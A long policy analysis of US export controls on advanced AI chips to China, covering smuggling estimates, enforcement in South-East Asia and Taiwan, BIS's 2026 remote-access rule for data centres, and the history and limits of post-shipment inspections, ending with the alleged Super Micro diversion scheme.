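Chinese procurement records show that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for its management school in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or roughly $130,000. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001. It bought the chips from a little-known local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), another Reuters investigation. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters' questions.

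These two chips may not have come through a third country. China had admitted its first licensed H200s in August, so a dealer could have resold some to a buyer that the licence terms excluded. The university also rented servers with A100 and A800 chips, which may have been sold before the restrictions, since Nvidia could lawfully sell A100s to most Chinese customers until October 2022 and A800s until a year later.

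Under each of two contracts from January 2026, the university's cybersecurity school paid about 441,000 yuan for seven months' use of a service running on servers with eight H200s each. The first licensed deliveries came seven months later. If the suppliers provided what they promised, the servers had either entered China without a licence or were outside the country.

Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found other universities and institutes doing much the same. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that works from public records, counted at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were often a small part of much larger contracts. The quantities are small, but the purchases suggest that a Chinese institution on a US blacklist can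 buy restricted chips through an ordinary tender.

### Estimates of the total

Nobody has been able to count the smuggled chips directly. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, but that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers as fronts, buy in bulk from server builders or chip companies, and send part of each order to China. CNAS used known cases to choose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. It then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from those ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and took the median result. The range of estimates is so wide mainly because little is known about how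 many fronts exist.

As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have reasons to exaggerate.

The Financial Times based its $1 billion figure on evidence from the selling side of the trade, including interviews with traders, sales contracts, and photographs of packaging and installations. The figure covers about three months from April 2025, after Washington had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a reprint of the investigation, one distributor compares the trade to a seafood market with no shortages. One reseller alone reportedly handled about $400 million worth. The photographs showed the logos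 of Super Micro, Dell and Asus, all of which said they complied strictly with export controls and acted against partners who did not. The newspaper did not suggest that they knew about the sales.

Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion would have bought about 24,000 chips at Chinese black-market prices. Four quarters at that rate would total just under 100,000 chips, somewhat below the CNAS estimate for 2024. But the newspaper could count only the sales it found, so the actual total may be higher.

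Epoch AI's own estimate, from April 2026, is the most detailed so far. It covers smuggling through the end of 2025 and is measured in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its computing power. A B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, and an A100 as about a third of one. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch's unweighted count for 2024 is 169,000 chips, fairly close to CNAS's figure. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier built on the CNAS model to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together.

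Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways and combined the results. First, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of the trade is detected, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud find detection rates of 25% and 33%. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If investigators have found 100,000 chips, the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

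The second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It gives about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The similarity is encouraging, but the two methods are not fully independent, since some of the same chips probably appear in both. The second method also takes its main assumptions from CNAS.

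Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed total. Without them, it would fall to about 30,000 H100-equivalents. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a front company bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth that did. In the Megaspeed case, the missing chips may yet be accounted for. Dealers advertise so openly that smuggling of hundreds of thousands of chips still seems more likely than not, but I would not rely heavily on any particular figure.

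### What Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia have done

Singapore was the first of the three to prosecute. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over $390 million worth of servers that they were suspected of diverting. Press reports linked the case to chips for DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Epoch AI's list has two entries, under the names Li Ming and Aperia, that together cover about 15,600 chips and add up to the same $390 million. Fraud charges suit a transit state because its prosecutors can focus on what the buyer told the supplier and don't have to enforce American export law.

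Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight chips per server, that would be nearly 600 chips. Taiwan had added Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip designer and chip manufacturer, to its export blacklist in June 2025.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice from anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from the country or moves them through it. The government relied on a catch-all provision in its Strategic Trade Act of 2010, which was passed after SCOPE had made centrifuge parts near Kuala Lumpur.

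Trade statistics suggest that a substantial trade in restricted chips passed through Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce such a gap, because smugglers have to deceive customs officers in Malaysia but have less to hide in China, where selling the chips is legal. Part of the gap could also have an innocent explanation, since two countries' figures often disagree when goods travel through a third port such as Hong Kong. In addition, not every server contains restricted chips. C4ADS looked for individual shipments and traced only 50 through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, so the average shipment was worth about as much as one server at Earthmade's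 prices.

A transit state has several reasons to hesitate to enforce American controls. No UN resolution obliges it to do so. Singapore's government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, though it does enforce those agreed multilaterally. Strict enforcement could also anger China and discourage investment. Megaspeed's records include projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and a government that wants data centres may be reluctant to ask who will use them. Checks also take time, which matters to a port that competes on speed.

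Transit countries that do little about chip diversion now face greater consequences. In CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026), analysts warned that the affair could narrow Singapore's options in the chip trade and slow business for companies there. Days later, the United States announced its licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Malaysia was included even though its own permit requirement had been in force for 16 months. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so the delays will mainly affect local and other foreign companies.

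## How do US end-use rules now apply to AI chips and data centres?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that it was barred from buying. For a customer willing to work over the internet, renting was the easier way to get American computing power because it required no false papers or relabelled boxes. The November 2026 rule is meant to close this route by treating a data centre's choice of customers as an end use.

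### Why renting was lawful

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. A company that rents a server sends in data and receives results but never takes possession of the chips. In January 2009 BIS said in an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The first opinion came more than 13 years before the United States began restricting AI chips.

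For sales, by contrast, BIS has since October 2023 required a licence to send restricted chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence to buy a rack of H100s for a data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could buy the same rack without a licence and rent it to the subsidiary. Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that data centres could legally supply computing power to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent until BIS acted.

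This mismatch is BIS's main argument for the new control. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS fears that Chinese developers could use rented chips to train models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation. The argument is sound, though limited. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia can copy the finished weights to Beijing, and the model will work just as well there.

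### The guidance of May 2025

BIS first tried to deal with rentals through its existing catch-all rules. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Under the statement, an exporter might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and that the model would serve a weapons of mass destruction programme or military intelligence. A provider that already owned the chips might need a licence before it began such work.

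The second condition made the statement hard to apply. A seller might learn that a data centre had a Chinese tenant, but it could hardly know that a general-purpose model would later help an intelligence service. The controls still did not cover training for ordinary commercial use.

BIS published separate guidance on diversion the same day. It listed warning signs for sellers, such as a customer that could not show that its data centre had the power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering. Checking this can expose an importer that never intends to install the chips, but it would not reveal that a genuine data centre has Chinese tenants.

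In January 2026 BIS addressed remote access again, this time for chips it was willing to license to China itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the customer screening it required of Chinese H200 buyers was meant to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Those conditions did not apply to data centres in Malaysia or Singapore.

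### How section 744.24 works

BIS filed the new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which means that it applies at once and the public comments afterwards, in this case until 19 January 2027. BIS relied on the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice beforehand, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains. BIS did not draft it alone. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the writing to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the term that federal agencies now use for AI, under an executive order.)

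The central provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows at the time of the transaction that a data centre will use them to give certain foreign companies a large amount of computing power. As elsewhere in the EAR, "knows" includes being aware that this use is highly probable.

The companies concerned are those headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there. Country Group D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea, but China matters most here. The data centre's location makes no difference to this test, so a sale to a data centre in Norway needs a licence if the seller knows that the computing power is for Alibaba.

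Section 744.24 is not strictly a catch-all, because it covers only chips on the control list and the servers that contain them. Like a catch-all, though, it applies when the seller knows of the forbidden use. Foreign products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt from the EAR, but Morrison Foerster explains that sellers can't rely on this exemption under section 744.24 when they have that knowledge.

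BIS will review applications case by case, so a Chinese customer may still get access, but the government now at least receives an application.

### How many chips reach the threshold?

The control applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H100 has the same computing speed as an H200, so its TPP is also about 15,800:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758$$

Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second in an eight-chip server, and about 2,500 trillion in the company's 72-chip racks.

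| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the threshold | Equivalent hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 | about 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 in a server | 36,000 | 333 | about 42 eight-chip servers |
| B200 in a rack | 40,000 | 300 | just over four racks |

Ninety-five servers would cost about $27 million at $280,000 each, roughly the price in the Earthmade indictment. The largest rentals are far bigger. One entry in Megaspeed's records was for 440 Blackwell systems for Alibaba's subsidiary. If each was a 72-chip rack, the order was about a hundred times the threshold.

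But 758 H100s can still do a lot of computing, because TPP measures speed and the threshold doesn't limit how long the chips run. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing power as H100s. A customer renting 758 H100s could use that many chip-hours in about five months without crossing the threshold. Leading models now need much more computing power than V3 did, so the threshold is more likely to slow the largest Chinese developers than to stop small ones.

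A customer could also try to stay below the threshold by renting from several sites. BIS therefore adds together "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in Kuala Lumpur and 400 in Johor. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if the two are linked, their combined total of about 14.2 million TPP triggers the control.

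If the sites are not linked, the customer has 900 chips and the control does not apply. Ten unconnected operators could each supply 700 chips. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would work quite well for answering users' questions with a finished model.

It is also unclear whether an operator should count several Chinese customers at one site separately or together. BIS's introduction to the rule describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes compute supplied to "companies". The law firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power for these customers from the rest and comment on how BIS adds up the total. A cautious operator would count all its Chinese customers together.

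### The exception for recommender systems

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show. It says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Garekar names Sea Limited, a Singapore company that owns an online marketplace, and TikTok's local operations as likely beneficiaries.

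The exception looks difficult to check. ByteDance, which created TikTok, recommends videos and also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both. A company that rents ByteDance a thousand chips may know what the contract says they are for, but it normally can't see what runs on them, and customers with trade secrets have good reasons not to let it.

### Later changes of use

A data centre might buy chips for local customers and take on a Chinese tenant a year later. Its supplier would not have known about this use and would have broken no rule. BIS therefore also requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a licence before the Chinese customers' access exceeds the threshold. This applies even if that company took no part in the original export.

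BIS can do this without declaring that renting is an export, because a new end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips stay in the same rack. The licence requirement applies to the chip, and Wiley reads the rule as considerably narrowing BIS's older view of computing services without entirely overturning it.

Operators that were already serving such customers when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is milder than the usual threat of fines and prison, perhaps because continuing an existing service involves no new export or transfer. But the threat could still work, because an operator that can't buy the next generation of Nvidia chips may soon lose its customers.

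### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. This requirement has no threshold and does not depend on what the seller knows. BIS says it imposed the requirement because the five countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

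The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that the seller reports the transaction. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore equip data centres in Singapore without applying for a licence, while a Singaporean competitor has to wait for one. Garekar describes the result as a two-tier market. The exclusion covers only this requirement, so section 744.24 would still apply if Microsoft wanted to rent a thousand H100s in Singapore to Alibaba.

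Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 1,000 B200s and tells its supplier that it will rent 500 of them to Alibaba. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, and also under section 744.24 because 500 B200s total 18 million TPP. If the operator planned to rent Alibaba only 300, the total would be 10.8 million and only the licence requirement for Malaysia would apply. If an operator in Japan planned to rent Alibaba 300, its supplier would need no licence on either ground.

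BIS tightened the rules for chip factories at the same time. A factory must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is approved or the factory can show otherwise. The rule allows fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country that faces a licence requirement, to make it harder for those designers to have restricted chips made to order.

### Chinese-owned buyers in California

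On 25 November, six days after the rule took effect, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. One was RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose. Faisal writes in *CBS Investigation* (2026), a summary of the findings, that RiCloud was on Nvidia's list of preferred partners, which gave it priority access to the best chips. RiCloud's parent is Yuxing InfoTech, but Nvidia's public filings classed the sales as domestic. The other customer changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026).

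These companies seem to fit the exclusion for American buyers, because BIS's summary of the rule excludes companies with either their headquarters or their ultimate parent in the United States. If the summary is read literally, the exclusion would cover a firm headquartered in San Jose, whoever owned it. Morrison Foerster refers to "qualifying" American buyers, so the detailed conditions may be stricter.

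Even on the literal reading, the exclusion would not let a Chinese-owned firm equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, because the older requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent would still apply. The exclusion also would not help the firm sell the chips to an independent Malaysian company, because the buyer would be Malaysian. CBS found that some of the Chinese-owned firms had leased or sold chips to companies in South-East Asia. Many such sales needed no licence before 19 November, but sales to companies in four South-East Asian countries now need one.

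The more serious gap is that Nvidia's sale to a company in San Jose, California, is not an export, so nobody applies for a licence. If the company later ships the chips abroad, it is the exporter and has to decide whether its own ownership or its customer's requires a licence. This was also the difficulty with Earthmade, though CBS did not report that the two companies had broken the law.

The company could also keep the chips in San Jose and let customers in China use them remotely. Section 744.24 does not seem to cover this. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip that stays in California after an American factory or importer delivers it there undergoes none of these. A Chinese developer that loses access to rented chips in Johor could therefore try to rent chips in the United States. BIS would probably notice a very large American data centre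 with mainly Chinese customers, but it would need some other legal power to intervene.

In December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* found that another Nvidia partner worked with four blacklisted Chinese entities. The headquarters test doesn't apply to a company with a large Chinese shareholder if its headquarters and ultimate parent are in another country. BIS still tells exporters and data centres to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Finding some is a reason to ask more questions, but a minority stake does not by itself make the company Chinese under the rule.

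### Subsidiaries of blacklisted companies

BIS has another ownership rule, but it is not in force. In September 2025 it published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List and similar blacklists to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. Before that, a blacklisted firm could set up a subsidiary under a new name, and sellers could deal with the subsidiary until BIS listed it too.

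BIS suspended the rule for one year in November 2025, after the United States and China agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension by two months, until 10 January 2027. BIS did not explain in the notice why it chose two months.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced chips than for other goods, because the headquarters test already covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Its main effect for chips is on whom BIS approves inside China. New Matrix, which Commerce cleared to handle H200s, had owners with links to the blacklisted firm Wise Road. Under the rule, Commerce would have had to establish how much of New Matrix any blacklisted company owned. While the rule is suspended, officials can consider such links but don't have to treat them as decisive.

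### What can a data centre know?

Garekar writes that data centres in Singapore will now have to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership to make sure that none of the clients are shell companies or subsidiaries of Chinese firms. A large operator with a few big tenants can probably do this, because it negotiates contracts worth millions of dollars with them and can ask for ownership records before it signs.

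The task is harder when the tenant is a cloud company. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator also needs to know about the tenant's customers, and possibly about those customers' own customers. A Singaporean cloud company might rent 1,000 chips and resell them by the hour to several hundred accounts, some in the names of newly registered firms. The operator would deal only with the cloud company, much as a server manufacturer may deal only with its distributor.

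The knowledge standard partly protects an operator that has inquired and found no red flags. But BIS says the new control requires "robust due diligence", and operators can't yet tell how far down the chain they must check. They may therefore refuse customers with any Chinese connection, including some that the rule allows.

A manufacturer loses sight of a valve once it ships, but a data-centre operator deals with its tenant every month and can see how many chips the tenant uses, who pays and where staff log in from. If the tenant's identity turns out to be false, the operator can cut off its access the same day. It is therefore more reasonable to hold data centres responsible for a change of use than to hold most exporters responsible for one.

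### The dispute over past rentals

Lawyers have also objected to what BIS says about the past. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements on earlier data-centre deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators could rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley concludes that US export controls did not bar operators from providing remote access before the new rule.

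BIS writes that a licence was already necessary to export advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters or parents in China, and part of the difficulty may be the word "for". If it means "to", this is the old rule on sales. But it could also cover exports to a Malaysian company that bought a thousand chips because Alibaba had agreed in advance to rent all of them. On that reading, some of the largest deployments in South-East Asia may have been unlawful from the start.

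A court would probably ask why BIS needed a new rule if the old one already covered such deals. That will not reassure operators much, since few of them can risk fighting the agency that licenses their next shipment. The dispute also affects the 90-day deadline, because an operator that applies for a licence has to describe its existing service and may worry that BIS will use the description against it.

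### Why these five countries?

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for its choice. It also questions whether new licences will reduce diversion more than better enforcement of the existing rules would. The choice of Malaysia and Singapore is easy to explain because many suspected shipments went through them, and the Tampa defendants allegedly used Thailand. Brazil does not feature in the best-known prosecutions. Taiwan and India are not on the list, although suspected shipments went through both. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, as in many nuclear cases, but the governments concerned cannot judge that.

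Sales data can also be misleading about where chips are used. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips in use, according to 2025 statistics cited in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country. He expected a manageable effect on this trade and was more concerned about companies that use chips in Singapore. His government is now discussing "trusted access" for these companies with Washington.

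BIS has warned that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance with import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. China threatened countermeasures the day after BIS filed the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A government in South-East Asia could therefore face US penalties if it enforces the rule too loosely, or Chinese retaliation if it enforces it too strictly.

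The rule has been easier to defend in Washington. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it closed loopholes China had exploited for years. Whether it does so depends on whether BIS can enforce it. The agency now has to review licences for five more countries, including one with one of the world's busiest ports, and find out who is using chips in data centres worldwide. The evidence of a rental is in contracts, payments and login records, mostly in other countries, so BIS will need help from the governments whose companies it has just restricted.

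Wong has offered to facilitate American checks in Singapore. But Garekar reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help with its own investigations, especially into Super Micro, despite repeated requests.

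## Do inspections after shipment catch diversion?

The American checks that Singapore has offered to help with are mostly visits. An official goes to the address in the paperwork, asks to see the goods and compares them with what the exporter declared. BIS calls this a post-shipment verification. It also visits some buyers before deciding whether to grant a licence, and counts both kinds of visit as end-use checks.

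### How BIS arranges a visit

*Export Controls* (2004), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), is still the most detailed public account of these visits. BIS could not visit every buyer, so it chose cases by destination, item, stated use and the companies involved. It gave priority to "choke-point" technologies, which would significantly advance a weapons programme or which such a programme was trying to acquire. BIS could also check goods that had needed no licence, which matters for chips because most sales to South-East Asia needed none until November 2026.

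Special agents who flew in from the United States made most of the visits, and embassy staff made the rest. BIS told them to find out whether the goods were at the facility, whether the company could account for the whole shipment, and whether it was using the goods as the licence stated. They also had to note anything improper and any evasive answers. They then rated the check as favourable, unfavourable, inconclusive or limited. In one limited check, an Indian company had moved a computer to its office in another city, so the agents never saw it.

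These agents can make arrests and carry out search warrants at home, but abroad they have no police powers and may not conduct an investigation during a visit. They see only what the company agrees to show them, and in some countries they need the government's permission to visit. When GAO did its review, Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of a visit. India had refused access to some sites but became more open in 2003. China limited the number of checks each year and set the procedure for them.

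In April 2004 the United States and China exchanged letters on end-use visits. BIS sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges each visit and sends its own officials along. The buyer therefore knows inspectors are coming, and the ministry can block a visit by not replying.

When a visit is blocked, BIS's main response is to add the company to the Unverified List, a public register of foreign companies whose legitimacy it couldn't confirm. Sellers can't use licence exceptions for a company on the list. If the goods need no licence, the seller must first get a signed statement from the buyer about how the goods will be used. These requirements partly substitute for the missing inspection.

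In October 2022 BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List and set deadlines for governments to allow checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to that list. After 60 more days without a check, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. China began to allow more visits, and that December BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List. Russia did not co-operate, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. The threat seems to work when the government wants its companies to keep buying American goods.

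In recent years BIS has completed more than a thousand end-use checks a year and kept about a dozen export control officers abroad. CNAS noted in 2025 that one officer covered both South-East Asia and Australia. BIS's entire budget was $191 million in fiscal year 2025. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would leave BIS short of resources.

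### A visit for every supercomputer

Congress once tried requiring a visit to every machine instead of a selection. In 1996 the Californian company Silicon Graphics shipped four powerful computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two nuclear weapon design laboratories. IBM machines reached the other, Arzamas-16, through a reseller. The United States had recently begun allowing many such computers to go to civilian users in Russia without a licence, leaving sellers to judge which users were civilian.

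Inspectors did not discover these sales. They became widely known after Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, spoke openly about the purchases in January 1997. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003.

In November 1997 Congress added rules on computer exports to the annual defence authorisation act. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to any of about 50 countries, including Russia, China, India and Israel. The department then had to visit each machine after delivery.

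The law gave BIS no right of entry, so China, which had not yet agreed to regular visits, was a large gap from the start. Computers also improved so quickly that ordinary business servers soon passed the original threshold of 2,000 MTOPS. Successive presidents raised the threshold, which reached 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. This exempted most of the machines, which kept the number of visits manageable. In 2006 GAO criticised the president's justification for the threshold because it did not fully address what the 1997 law required.

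A law requiring a visit for every AI chip would run into the same problem sooner. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Even if an inspector could check a whole data centre in one visit, BIS would have to keep returning, because the owner could sell the chips the following week.

### What GAO found

For its 2004 review, GAO analysed licences for 14 "countries of concern", which appeared on at least five of 12 government lists of countries linked to terrorism or weapons proliferation. Commerce approved 7,680 dual-use licences for these countries in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. It completed post-shipment checks on 428 of them, or about 6%.

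GAO's staff read the reports on all 428 checks, surveyed the agents who had carried out such visits, and watched a team at work in Russia. They also spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia.

The agents rated 82% of the checks favourable, but in 62 of those, more than one in six, no agent had seen the item. In January 2003, for example, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras for demonstrations. All but one of the cameras were elsewhere in Russia. The agents accepted the company's account and gave a favourable rating.

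In 104 of the 428 visits, agents went to the importer's office instead of the end user's. They rated 57 of these visits favourable. An importer can prove that it received the goods and produce a record of their sale, but it may know little more than the exporter about what its customer did with them.

Nearly every licence also set conditions, such as a ban on military use, and agents often did not check them. Nine of the 25 companies told GAO that officials had not asked about the conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. When asked for its copy, one Indian company produced the sales contract because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of payment.

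GAO sent its survey to 35 agents, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of those had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that together accounted for 89% of the checks. In February 2003, a better-prepared team of government engineers spent a day learning about a particular type of chip-making equipment before inspecting it in China, and was able to confirm that the company had kept to its licence.

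Unfavourable checks had little effect. After 81 of them worldwide, Commerce put 53 companies on an internal watch list that exporters could not see, but those companies could still receive licences. A senior official explained that an unfavourable check was the opinion of two individuals. The department's database did not show which investigations had begun with a visit, but officials said that none of the closed enforcement cases had.

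Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on training and conditions but disputed its conclusion that the checks gave only limited assurance, saying GAO had overestimated their intended role. GAO replied that the department had called the checks the first line of defence in its own guidance. In a separate 2004 review of missile and drone technology, GAO found that the United States had made too few visits to tell how well buyers were complying. BIS then reviewed a selection of those exports and reported largely favourable results.

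These figures are more than 20 years old, and BIS has since changed its training and added officers. The figures also can't show how much diversion the visits missed, because an agent who never sees the goods can't know whether they are still there. The Super Micro case gives a rare view of a failed inspection from the side of the people being inspected.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the Californian server maker Super Micro, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a Taiwanese broker. Prosecutors also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, who remains at large. Sun has since pleaded guilty, while Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The account below is the prosecution's and comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge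 U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

The defendants allegedly arranged for a company in South-East Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan. After delivery, a logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

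The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect in the middle of that May, which may explain the rush. Fortune (2026) quotes a message from Liaw in the indictment: "Let us run fast before May 13!" When another executive sent him a news story about chip smuggling and wrote that he was worried, Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent him a Justice Department announcement of new smuggling arrests. Prosecutors say he replied with a row of crying emojis and carried on.

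As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly controlled the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it bought.

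City of Hialeah Employees’ Retirement System's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a shareholder lawsuit against Super Micro, cites press reports from December 2024 that Nvidia had also asked large distributors to spot-check customers in South-East Asia. Nvidia did so because the Commerce Department had asked it how its chips were reaching China. Super Micro was one of the companies Nvidia asked, and a Super Micro director was allegedly helping to send the chips to China.

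For the audits, the group allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers. The operation was so large that the organisers had to arrange meals and vans for the people setting up the replicas, Fortune (2026) reports. Super Micro's auditors counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes, but prosecutors say the real ones were already in China.

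The Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification that December. The day before, on 18 December, a surveillance camera in the warehouse recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto some of the same dummies and their boxes. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and made false statements to the Commerce officer.

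The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and has not said whether the officer was deceived. The indictment came three months later, so the visit may have contributed to it. But the evidence prosecutors have described is mostly messages and camera footage, and even a perfect inspection in December would have come seven months after the largest known shipments.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment had not included the obstruction count. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw knew or did.

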